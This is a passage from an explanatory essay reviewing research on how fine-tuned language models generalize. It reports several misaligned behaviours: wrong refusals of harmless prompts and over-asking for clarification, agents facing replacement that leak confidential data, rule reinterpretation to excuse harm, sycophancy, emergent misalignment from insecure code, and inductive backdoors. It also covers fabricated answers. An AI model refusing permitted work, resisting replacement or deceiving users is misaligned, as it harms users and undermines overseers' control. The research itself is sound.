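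That figure makes the method look a little better than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. Both choices tend to raise a correlation. But the trend appeared across many layers and was almost absent in the original models. When the researchers told the original models to act evil, distance from the training data had no consistent effect. So fine-tuning on bad examples does something different from switching on an evil character.

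Changing only the format of the examples, for instance from advice to code with the same content, reduced misaligned responses by an average of 52.5%. Soligo and colleagues had reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues, however, found that the directions agree closely when datasets share a format, such as medical and financial advice, but found essentially no agreement between medical advice and insecure code in an Olmo model. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model even raised its misalignment rate from about 4% to 15%.

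These results suggest that the learned rule weakens gradually as prompts get further from the examples, with distance depending on how the model represents prompts rather than how a person would classify their subject matter. A clean choice between "medicine only" and "everything" is the exception, and it required the KL penalty.

Some of the spread may not reflect a learned rule. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers written by people, with the highest-rated answers in one dataset and the lowest-rated in another. The bad answers caused more misalignment, but even the good ones caused some. Further training of almost any kind can erode earlier safety training, so a harmful answer about marriage isn't by itself evidence that the model learned "be harmful". Differences in response length can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to undo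 misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to response length, and the quick recovery disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths.

### Bird names and the nineteenth century

A harmless dataset best illustrates the role of familiarity. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples for three epochs (passes through the data). Each prompt asked for the name of a bird species, and each response was a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. The tuned model behaved as if it lived in the nineteenth century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states.

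Betley and colleagues explain this with the same two ingredients as the Bayesian calculation above. Let *M* be the ordinary modern assistant, *H* an assistant that speaks from the nineteenth century on every subject, and *B* one that does so only when naming birds. For the training data *D*,

$$P(D \mid H) \gg P(D \mid M), \qquad P(D \mid B) \approx P(D \mid H)$$

A modern assistant would almost never give 208 archaic names in a row, so the data is strong evidence against *M*. It can't distinguish *H* from *B*, because every prompt asks for a bird, so the choice between those two depends on the prior.

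They suggest that pretraining favours *H*. The training text contains many nineteenth-century speakers, real and fictional, and presumably none who become Victorian only when someone mentions birds. The model should therefore have a well-developed representation of the first kind of speaker and none of the second. Fine-tuning with so few examples and a LoRA update probably can't build much that isn't there already.

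This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and Betley and colleagues present it as speculation. They propose comparing the norms of the two solutions, as in the medical case, but did not do so. Some modern people, such as historians of ornithology, also use old bird names, and a model that imitated one of them would know that the United States has 50 states. Presumably such people seldom give an obsolete name when simply asked to name a bird, but reasons like this are easy to find once we know which rule the model learned.

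Betley and colleagues saw a similar effect outside the bird example when they fine-tuned a model to name only Israeli dishes. The model gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Internal measurements showed increased activity in features related to Israel in general, but not in features related to Israeli food. This training also strengthened a broad concept that the model already had.

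Chance can also matter. In a separate experiment, the training prompts contained a hidden numerical pattern that determined which US president the model should imitate. The runs differed only in their random seed, but some learned the pattern and others didn't. During the second epoch, the successful runs quickly improved from guessing to perfect accuracy on presidents left out of training. The training loss fell smoothly in both groups, so it couldn't be used to tell which runs had learned the pattern.

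*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (2024), an older experiment, found a similar split without any pretraining. Its training data fit both a rule based on counting and a rule based on hierarchical structure. LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, consistently learned the hierarchical rule, while transformers, the kind behind current language models, learned various rules depending on the seed and the training settings. Architecture evidently affects which rule a model learns, but it doesn't always determine the rule for transformers.

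### Changing what comes before fine-tuning

If familiarity matters, the same fine-tuning should have different effects on models with different histories. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, using copies of Olmo 3 that its developers had saved throughout pretraining and released. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code made some copies more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly from earlier to later copies.

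The copies also alternated between rules when given examples in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contains a few arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by "68 − 60". A model that continues the sequence replies 4, and one that does the arithmetic replies 8. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion, while its scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable.

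In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately created the kind of differences that Wen and colleagues had observed as a result of pretraining. A model spec is a developer's document setting out how a model should behave and why. The researchers generated many documents discussing a spec and trained the model on them between pretraining and fine-tuning.

In their simplest experiment, the fine-tuning data were conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences were consistent with a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or just a taste in cheese. Before this fine-tuning, one copy of a Llama base model was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. The dataset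 *Model Spec Midtraining - Pro-America vs Pro-Affordability* includes a review of an organic Monterey Jack from California, supposedly written by Llama.

Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The documents did, to some extent, tell the models which values to have. But the values showed up less strongly in new areas when the researchers followed the documents with general instruction training and left out the cheese conversations. The documents made one explanation of the preferences more available, and the cheese examples then strengthened it.

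The same method worked on a much more serious behaviour. In tests of "agentic misalignment", the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by harmful means such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no tools and no such opportunities to cause harm. Combining the documents with fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

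Li, Wichers and their co-workers varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that the documents made less difference as the number grew. The documents still helped at every size, and with them Qwen2.5-32B needed about one-fortieth as many examples for the same result. But Qwen3-32B, when fine-tuned on examples with written reasoning, eventually did as well without the documents. By then both versions took almost no harmful actions, so the test could not have shown any remaining difference. The documents seem most useful when there are few examples, which is also when the most rules fit them.

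The content of the documents also mattered. Some models trained on a spec of bare rules reinterpreted the rules to excuse harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% when the spec added detailed subrules, and 2% when it explained the values behind the rules. A list of rules doesn't state their purpose, and explaining the values partly does.

### Sports teams, music and politics

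The associations people have with a dataset can be a poor guide to how a model will generalize from it. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 98 examples in which the favourite team was from a coastal US state, and another on 99 in which it was from the South. He expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Neither did on nine political questions written in advance. The two models usually resembled each other, with no clear partisan direction.

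However, both tuned models had moved away from the original model. For instance, the original rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5 out of 9, while both tuned models often gave 0. Terry points out that, besides involving sport, both datasets show the assistant stating a preference without hedging in every example, whereas the original model tends to deny having opinions. The rule "state an opinion when asked" fits all 197 examples and would explain why the models changed in similar ways. But the models had also become less coherent, and some of the new answers may be noise.

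With other datasets, political associations did spread. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, none of which mentioned parties or politicians. The models shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and everyday tastes. So did models fine-tuned on 100 conversations about music, in which the assistant favoured country in one version and pop, indie and hip-hop in the other.

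Several differences might explain the contrast with Terry's result. The music answers were conversational and had many cues pointing the same way, while Terry's were only team names. The base models also differed, and the economics effect was much weaker when Graham and colleagues repeated it with Gemma 3, a smaller Google model. Nobody has yet swapped the datasets and models to see which difference matters.

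Adopting a conservative character seems to explain only part of what the economics model learned. When asked to choose between physical directions, the right-trained models chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" about 54% of the time, up from 47%. In the left-trained models, the share fell to about 41%. Conservatives aren't known to prefer these directions, so an association between words is the likelier cause. This suggests that a model can carry over something from its training that no human character would explain.

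The setting in which the examples appear also affects how far a behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The more a prompt moved the model's internal activity away from its default state, the more the learned behaviour was confined to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

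An intervention by Zhao and colleagues supports a causal reading. They first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt. They then used the playful prompt to teach it sycophancy, meaning approval of users' wrong solutions. Sycophancy was 5.6 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under others, compared with 26 points without the first step. Most tuning examples are given under the default prompt, so what a model learns from them should spread widely.

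### Simplest by which measure?

People often summarize such findings by saying that models prefer the simplest rule. This sounds right for bad medical advice, since "give harmful advice" is shorter than "give harmful advice on medical questions". The shorter rule also depends on fewer features, which is how Aaronson and colleagues measured simplicity, and takes a smaller change to the weights.

The bird names are harder to explain by simplicity. "Use old names for birds" seems a modest rule, while speaking from the nineteenth century involves different geography, inventions and politics. The second rule is simple only to a model that already has "the nineteenth century" as a single concept. Similarly, the vocabulary of Goodman's speakers of "grue" and "bleen" determined which generalization looked short to them. Counting the words or features in a rule therefore measures its simplicity only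 relative to a particular speaker's vocabulary or a particular model's features.

The claim holds less well for facts. A model fine-tuned on the fact that A is more dangerous than B often fails to infer that B is less dangerous than A, though it is hard to think of a simpler inference. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts about invented celebrities. For some of these, every training example gave the name before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose from four names. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, but the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. It always preferred a name that had followed a description in training, whatever the question.

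When Lampinen and colleagues instead put all the training examples into the prompt, the same model got nearly every question right, so it had no difficulty with the inference itself. Fine-tuning had made particular words more likely in a particular position, and the reversed question needed other words there.

Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger system of invented animals, properties and categories, possibly because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. Lampinen and colleagues also put the training data in a model's prompt, had it write out reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning set. This brought the celebrity scores close to those of the model that had the facts in its prompt.

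But prompting doesn't always generalize better. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), models learned artificial languages either by fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language. The two methods performed similarly on strings from altered languages, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. So the narrow generalization in Lampinen's experiments may have more to do with recalling facts than with fine-tuning in general.

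After fine-tuning on 208 bird names, a model can respond as if it were in the nineteenth century, yet a model can fail to reverse a fact it has been trained on many times. This may be because a style or attitude can apply to every prompt in the same way, so one adjustment affects them all. To reverse a fact, the model must produce a particular name in response to a particular description, and training on the opposite order does little to teach that.

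If "simplest" just means "what training tends to find", the claim that a model learns the simplest rule is circular and predicts nothing. Comparing the norms of the two solutions avoids this, but requires training both first, so it is better at explaining a choice than predicting one. Distance in the original model's activity can be measured before fine-tuning. So can the model's behaviour with a few training examples in its prompt, which Graham and colleagues found to indicate the direction of the later shift.

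The medical experiments are discouraging for the developer with 300 screened questions. Unlike the answer-always rule, the answer-if-known rule needs a gate that detects whether the model knows the answer, and a gate makes mistakes. Suppose the gate wrongly triggers "I don't know" on six of her 300 questions, leaving the correct one-token answer with probability 0.01 on each. Those six mistakes add 6 × 4.61/300, or about 0.09, to the average loss. Her examples contain no unknown questions on which the gate could offset that increase.

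## How models learn a cue that merely accompanies the behaviour

A gate can also respond to the wrong feature. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network that had learned to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the image, and predicted pneumonia based on how common it was there. They call this kind of rule a shortcut, which does well on test data collected the same way as the training data but fails elsewhere because it relies on a feature that merely accompanied the intended one.

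Their simplest example is a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used the shape, the location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used the location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

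Several rules fit the pictures, so the pictures alone don't determine which one the network learns. We call the location rule a shortcut because people wanted the network to use shape, and the rule instead depends on location, which nobody meant to teach. The surface-cue rule is a shortcut in the same sense. The answer-always rule isn't quite one, since it doesn't depend on any feature of the question, but the same gap in the data can produce it.

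The way data is collected often introduces such cues. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) gives the insecure code from the emergent misalignment experiments as an example. The instructions for generating that code asked for subtle, hidden flaws, as if from a malicious programmer, so every example was insecure and also seemed to hide its flaws. When the experimenters presented the same kind of code as teaching material, the tuned model did not become generally misaligned.

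### Behaviours without a marked boundary

Each picture in the star dataset shows either a star or a moon, and we know which label is right for any new picture. It is harder to say when a model should refuse a request or write code, because developers collect examples of when to do these things but seldom specify when not to. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder case. Post-training is all training after pretraining, and its data come in "chunks", such as one dataset for code and another for refusals. The model has to learn when each behaviour applies from whatever distinguishes the chunks, which may include wording and formatting.

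Something in a prompt can trigger a useful behaviour in the wrong place. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted the user, replying, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The larger Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a son in his room as an amusing riddle to solve.

Murray and colleagues search for such cases with a program called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). It needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret. It proceeds as follows:

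1. A researcher writes a rubric that describes a behaviour and when it is out of place, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. SURF draws up to five attributes from a long list. An attribute is a short description of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian".
3. A language model writes a prompt that has all of these attributes, and the model under test responds to it.
4. Another model scores the response against the rubric from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means an unambiguous failure.
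5. After about 360 prompts, SURF keeps the highest-scoring ones and draws new attributes, favouring those that occur in them.

The weight of an attribute is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it. Suppose two prompts about inventors scored 90 and 80, and one prompt in Russian scored 40. "About an inventor" then has weight 170 and "in Russian" has weight 40, so SURF is about four times as likely to draw "about an inventor" in the next round. The scores usually stop rising after 5 to 15 rounds. Different searches end up with different kinds of prompts, so Murray and colleagues typically run 15 searches in parallel.

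They applied SURF to several leading models of late 2025 and to Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For each model and behaviour, the table gives the percentage of the 75 final prompts on which the model broke the rubric. "Ignored needs" means the model focused on the task and disregarded something else, such as the user's distress.

| Behaviour | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
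|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Ignored needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Wrong contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Wrong refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These figures come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often users encounter one. The 100 for Haiku's refusals means that SURF ended with 75 harmless prompts that Haiku refused. Tülu 3's high figures may be partly due to the attribute list, which Murray and colleagues extracted from Tülu 3's own training prompts. The low figures for mathematics could mean that models handle it well or that SURF is bad at finding failures there.

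The failures often recurred when the prompts were reworded. Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each of nine experiments in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly below the rate for the original wording. Individual failures can still depend on wording in ways that are hard to explain. For example, Haiku answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 tries, but in none of the 20 tries when the question was "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

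Most of these tests used a bare prompt. When Murray and colleagues added Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude, the failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce but didn't disappear.

### Tracing a failure to the training data

SURF can find a misplaced behaviour but can't identify its source. Murray and colleagues wrote TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) to do that. TURF needs access to the training data, so they used it on Tülu 3, for which Ai2 has released all the data, including about 940,000 fine-tuning examples.

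To prepare the data, TURF first has a language model write ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response. Another model turns every description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar lists. TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups, with "informal tone" and "casual register" in the same group.

Given a prompt on which the model failed, TURF then has one model describe the bad response and a second model choose the descriptions most responsible for the failure. The first model doesn't see the rubric, because a model that knew it tended to write useless descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions". TURF next finds the 1,000 training descriptions most similar to a chosen one, looks up their prompts, and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions occurs among those prompts. The suspected cue is the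 feature of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

SURF found that Tülu 3 writes unrequested code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. TURF traced this to the coding data, with a count of 831 out of 1,000 for "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary". The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those occurrences are in a single coding dataset. Training on this data unintentionally taught the model to associate "elucidate" with Python.

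The count isn't adjusted for how common a feature is in the data as a whole, so a very common feature could score well without having caused anything. A high count therefore only identifies a feature worth testing. To test a suspected cue, Murray and colleagues inserted it into prompts where it should make no difference.

One such cue was LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the others, and 65% of the responses use the Python library sympy. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it writes sympy code it may also make up the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the use of sympy rose by 50% and accuracy fell. Later reinforcement learning on mathematics problems had not removed this behaviour.

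They also rewrote 1,500 logical reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and were often a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, changed little on either measure, so the rewritten questions were not simply harder.

### "James Watt did not invent the airplane"

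The best evidence that models learn such cues from their training data is an experiment on inventions. Tülu 3's data include about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of these ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response says that they did not. Tülu 3 learned to reject these false claims, but it also rejected a true one. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did invent, it replied that he "did not invent the lightning rod".

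All 250 or so examples fit both "deny the invention if the claim is false" and "deny the invention if the question has this format". Questions about real inventions in the same format distinguish these two rules, but there were evidently too few of them. Murray and colleagues trained new models on different numbers of denied false claims and accepted true claims. Removing denials reduced the wrong answers about real inventors, and so did adding true claims. All of these models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so they kept the behaviour that the examples were meant to teach.

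The rest of the pushback data also contributed. When Murray and colleagues left out the whole set of 11,000 and varied only the invention examples, the models denied fewer true claims overall. So the 250 examples made the model deny inventions, and thousands of others made it more likely to deny claims in general.

Tülu 3 learned a similar habit from training data that contain several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13. It refused a wide range of harmless questions about that phone. This closely resembles the surface-cue rule in our example. If a developer wrote a few admissions of ignorance about one product, the model could learn to say "I don't know" whenever that product comes up.

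Murray and colleagues studied only single prompts and responses, which is a main limit of their work because real conversations go on for longer. Adding earlier exchanges to the invention questions made wrong denials less common, even when those exchanges were denials, presumably because the prompt then looked less like the training examples.

They also searched for causes only in the SFT data. When they compared Tülu 3 before and after its later training stages, they found that some learned cues had grown stronger and others weaker, in no pattern they could predict, but the cues generally remained. Researchers at Google DeepMind offer some support for focusing on SFT. They found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, but they warn that this may not hold for other models.

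### How "if X then Y" becomes "always Y"

A model can also learn to show a behaviour whether or not the condition for it is met. Google DeepMind's interpretability team saw this when training Gemini 3 Flash to have certain traits, partly by model spec midtraining, as described in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. A larger Gemini model invented a situation in which a trait mattered, wrote a response with the trait described in its system prompt, and revised the response. The team removed that system prompt and fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on the situations and revised responses.

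To train one trait, "appropriate agency", the team collected examples in which the user's question was vague and the model asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but the tuned model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

The team wanted to teach the model to ask for clarification when a question is vague. Since every question in the training examples was vague, a model that always asked for clarification would have fitted the data just as well. The training loss contains no term for clear questions, so nothing penalizes asking for clarification on them.

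A model with only two adjustable numbers shows why ignoring *X* may even be what training tends to produce. Let *x* be 1 when the question is vague and 0 when it is clear, and let

$$\text{log-odds of } Y = b + wx$$

Here *b* is the general tendency to ask for clarification and *w* is the extra tendency when the question is vague. Suppose *b* starts at −4 and *w* at 0, so the model asks for clarification 1.8% of the time on any question. Because every training question is vague, *x* is always 1, and each step of gradient descent raises *b* and *w* by the same amount. By the time the log-odds on vague questions reach +4, a probability of 98%, *b* and *w* have each risen by 4. On a clear question *x* is 0 and the log-odds are −4 + 4 = 0, so the model now asks for clarification half the time even though it has no reason to.

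The result is worse if the model represents vagueness weakly. If *x* is 0.5 for a vague question, the *w* term grows a quarter as fast as *b*. By the time the model asks for clarification on 98% of vague questions, it also does so on 92% of clear ones. Adding clear questions with direct answers to the training examples would fix this. They lower *b* but don't directly change *w*, so *w* has to rise for the model to keep asking for clarification on vague questions. A language model has billions of weights instead of two, but it too can learn a condition more easily when some of the examples don't meet it.

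The developer's 300 questions have the same structure, where *X* is "the model knows the answer" and *Y* is "answer confidently". Because *X* holds for every question, the examples don't show that answering should depend on it, and training strengthens whatever tendency to answer the base model already has.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can also spread a behaviour beyond the condition in which it was rewarded. OpenAI rewarded a playful style when users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, and the reward happened to favour metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, making them nearly 80 times as common per response there as elsewhere, so the setting clearly still mattered. But as training went on, mentions increased by almost the same proportion without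 the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI thinks the habit may also have spread because it fine-tuned later models on some of the earlier models' outputs.

### Removing a pattern or balancing it

No single example revealed the clarification problem, so the Google DeepMind team built a procedure that looks for patterns across a dataset. First, a language model reads batches of examples and lists the patterns that recur within each batch. Similar patterns are then merged, and only those found in more than one batch are kept. Finally, a model checks a larger sample for each remaining pattern and counts how often it is loosely present and how often it is unmistakable.

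The team suspected that one of these patterns, opening with validation of the user's feelings, was doing harm. The tuned model had been doing worse in a test where it plays a therapist and a simulated client tries to get it to endorse delusions. The team removed the examples with this opening and retrained the model. In another run, they removed the examples that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise. Each pattern had appeared in more than 20% of the data.

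Filtering reduced validating openings from 26% to 20% of responses, and opening verdicts from 52% to 41%. But both filtered models did about as well on the delusion test as the model trained on all the synthetic data, and all three did much better than a model trained on none of it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this is some evidence against its own suspicion. A pattern can be common in the data and affect the model's style without causing the failure that drew attention to it.

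The patterns also persisted to a surprising extent after the team removed the examples in which it had found them. Google DeepMind reports a more striking case in a separate study of filtering. When asked to summarize documents from 2026, Gemini models sometimes express doubt that it is that year. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo data, with responses written by a larger Gemini model, and it showed the same behaviour. Dropping the 734 prompts for which a response mentioned a date had almost no effect. Keeping those prompts but replacing their responses with the original Olmo ones removed the behaviour.

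Removal did work for the false inventions, perhaps because almost all the pressure to deny inventions came from one small group of examples. Examples that encouraged doubts about the date seem to have been spread throughout the Gemini responses, so removing the most obvious ones left the rest in place. Replacing a bad example with one of the right behaviour does more than removing it, because the replacement gives the model something to learn for exactly those prompts.

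Balancing the data looks like the better remedy, but the examples with and without the behaviour must differ only in the condition meant to trigger it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which an incidental cue, such as a user's name, accompanied every example of an unusual behaviour. On their own, these examples taught the models little about the cue, apparently because training linked the behaviour to the task. When the researchers added examples of the same task with neither the cue nor the behaviour, the models linked the behaviour to the cue instead.

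The models learned whatever distinguished the two groups. If our developer takes her known questions from a quiz and her unknown ones from a customer forum, she may teach the model to say "I don't know" to people who write like forum users. The invention questions suggest a better design, in which true and false claims have identical wording. For example, she could pair "Where is Benedict located?" with a question in the same form about a place the model knows.

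### Would more data solve the problem?

Adding more data doesn't seem to remove these cues by itself. Most photographs of cows show grass because cows usually stand on grass, so a much larger collection would have the same bias. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. The invention questions were a tiny part of Tülu 3's 940,000 examples, but the model still learned misleading cues from them. Larger models learn such cues too. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were all fine-tuned on the same SFT data, and all clearly learned the cues, though the smallest followed them most consistently.

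Variety is more promising. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) prove a result for a single-layer transformer. A special token appears twice in each sequence, and the model must output the token that followed its first appearance. In training, the same number of irrelevant tokens, ℓ, comes before each appearance, so the model can find the answer either by matching the special token or by copying the token in the middle of the sequence. Only matching works when the two numbers differ.

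Which rule the model learns depends on how varied the lengths are. Kawata and colleagues measure this by

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \,(q_\ell/\ell)}{\sum_\ell \,(q_\ell/\ell)}$$

where *q*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the share of training sequences with length ℓ. If all sequences have the same length, *R* is 1, and if the lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common, it is about 0.14. When *R* is high, the model learns the positional shortcut even from unlimited data. When *R* is low enough, it learns to match. The threshold falls as the number of different special tokens grows.

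This supports the objection more than one might expect, because the shortcut still fits every training sequence, however varied the lengths are. Variety makes the shortcut harder to learn, since the model needs a separate position to copy from for each length, while every sequence strengthens the same matching rule. But the variety has to be in the feature that the shortcut uses. Making the irrelevant tokens random did not discourage copying from the middle. The proof also concerns a very simplified model and training procedure, so it gives no threshold for how much variety a real assistant needs.

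Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of data in language models. The task was to write programs that combine two operations on a coloured grid. Some combinations have a one-step equivalent. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so the model can solve this example without combining anything. After fine-tuning on such examples, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 0.6% of new two-step problems within 64 attempts. After fine-tuning on examples with no one-step equivalent, it solved 18.3%. Using ten times as much of the first kind of data made no difference, while success with the second kind rose steadily to 33.6% as the number of examples increased from 0 to 250.

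Fine-tuning on data chosen to defeat shortcuts can make a model worse at ordinary examples. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports this for two models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning on more kinds of misleading cue made them more accurate on kinds they had not seen, but less accurate on ordinary images. Similarly, a question-answering model trained to be careful with tricky questions might start declining to answer easy ones.

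Mixing special-purpose examples with ordinary fine-tuning data also helped the Google DeepMind team. Their synthetic examples contained no tool use, and models trained without the ordinary data sometimes became worse at using tools. Ordinary data presumably also keep models from asking for clarification too often, since they contain many clear questions with direct answers. They would help our developer less, because nearly every factual question in them also comes with an answer. If she adds questions on chemistry, football and medieval France but keeps only those the base model can answer, her examples will cover more topics but still include no questions the model can't answer.

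## How fine-tuning teaches a model to make up answers

Most developers don't screen their questions as ours did. They collect good answers from people or from a stronger model, and those answers often contain facts that the model in training has never learned. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, saw this as a problem with training on human demonstrations, because the demonstrator may know more than the model. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, developed the argument in a 2023 talk, which the news site The Decoder summarized. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote it out in more detail. It has five steps:

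1. The people who write the answers know things the model doesn't, and they can't tell which things those are.
2. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to state these things anyway, since the loss doesn't depend on what the model knew beforehand.
3. The model can't reliably learn a fact from the single example that contains it.
4. It can learn to produce something of the right form, such as a plausible year when the question asks for a year of birth.
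5. When a user later asks about something the model doesn't know, it produces something of the right form.

According to The Decoder, Schulman pictured the model's knowledge as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on this graph. If the training data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the model already has the answer, it learns to give answers that it has. But a question about the name of the Han Solo film teaches the model to answer without having an answer if it has never come across *Solo*.

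*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the fourth step with the question "When was John Estes born?" and the answer "1987". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model which has never read about John Estes gives "1987" a probability of 0.001, because it might instead reply with a place or another question. Learning that such questions call for a recent year could raise this to 0.01, and the loss on the example would fall from 6.9 to 4.6. The model would still know nothing about John Estes, but it would do better on every training question about a year of birth, whereas memorizing his birth year would lower the loss on only one.

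Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model has to answer from memory, which excludes summarizing a text the user supplies or writing a story. He accepts that the model may simply memorize an unfamiliar answer, which he considers harmless but of little use, since the developer wants it to handle new questions. Some readers of his note thought that ordinary fine-tuning would only cause this kind of memorization. One pointed out that training on "Solo" makes "Solo" more likely the next time, which is what the developer wants. Because of this objection, the third step of the argument needs evidence.

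### How correct answers can mislead

The argument applies only when the training set includes questions the model can't answer. Our developer's screened set has none, so it fits the answer-always and answer-if-known rules equally well.

Suppose she had not screened her questions and the model lacked the answers to 36% of them, as PaLM 2-S did in the dataset described earlier. She would then be training it to give confident, correct answers to about 108 of the 300 questions that it didn't know. Each of these examples would contradict the rule she wants, and in the Bayesian calculation above, just three would raise the odds in favour of answer-always from 2 to 1 to about 1.9 million to 1.

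Each dataset contains 300 correct answers, but the two differ in how much of their content the base model knows, which proofreading can't reveal. The same dataset can be neutral for a large model and misleading for a small one. The Decoder reports that Schulman expected small models trained on ChatGPT's answers to fabricate more for this reason. Goldberg adds that such a model may also learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered, because ChatGPT couldn't answer them.

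Screening has its own drawback, because when our developer dropped the unknown questions, she removed every question on which the model could have learned to abstain. Goldberg notes that a learner who sees only demonstrations depends entirely on the teacher's choice of them, so a negligent teacher can leave it with the wrong rule by withholding some important examples.

### Slow learning, then errors

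Gekhman and colleagues tested how well a model learns unknown facts by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and record labels. They varied the share of Unknown questions, which the base model never answered correctly. They trained the model for 50 epochs, after which it reproduced every training answer.

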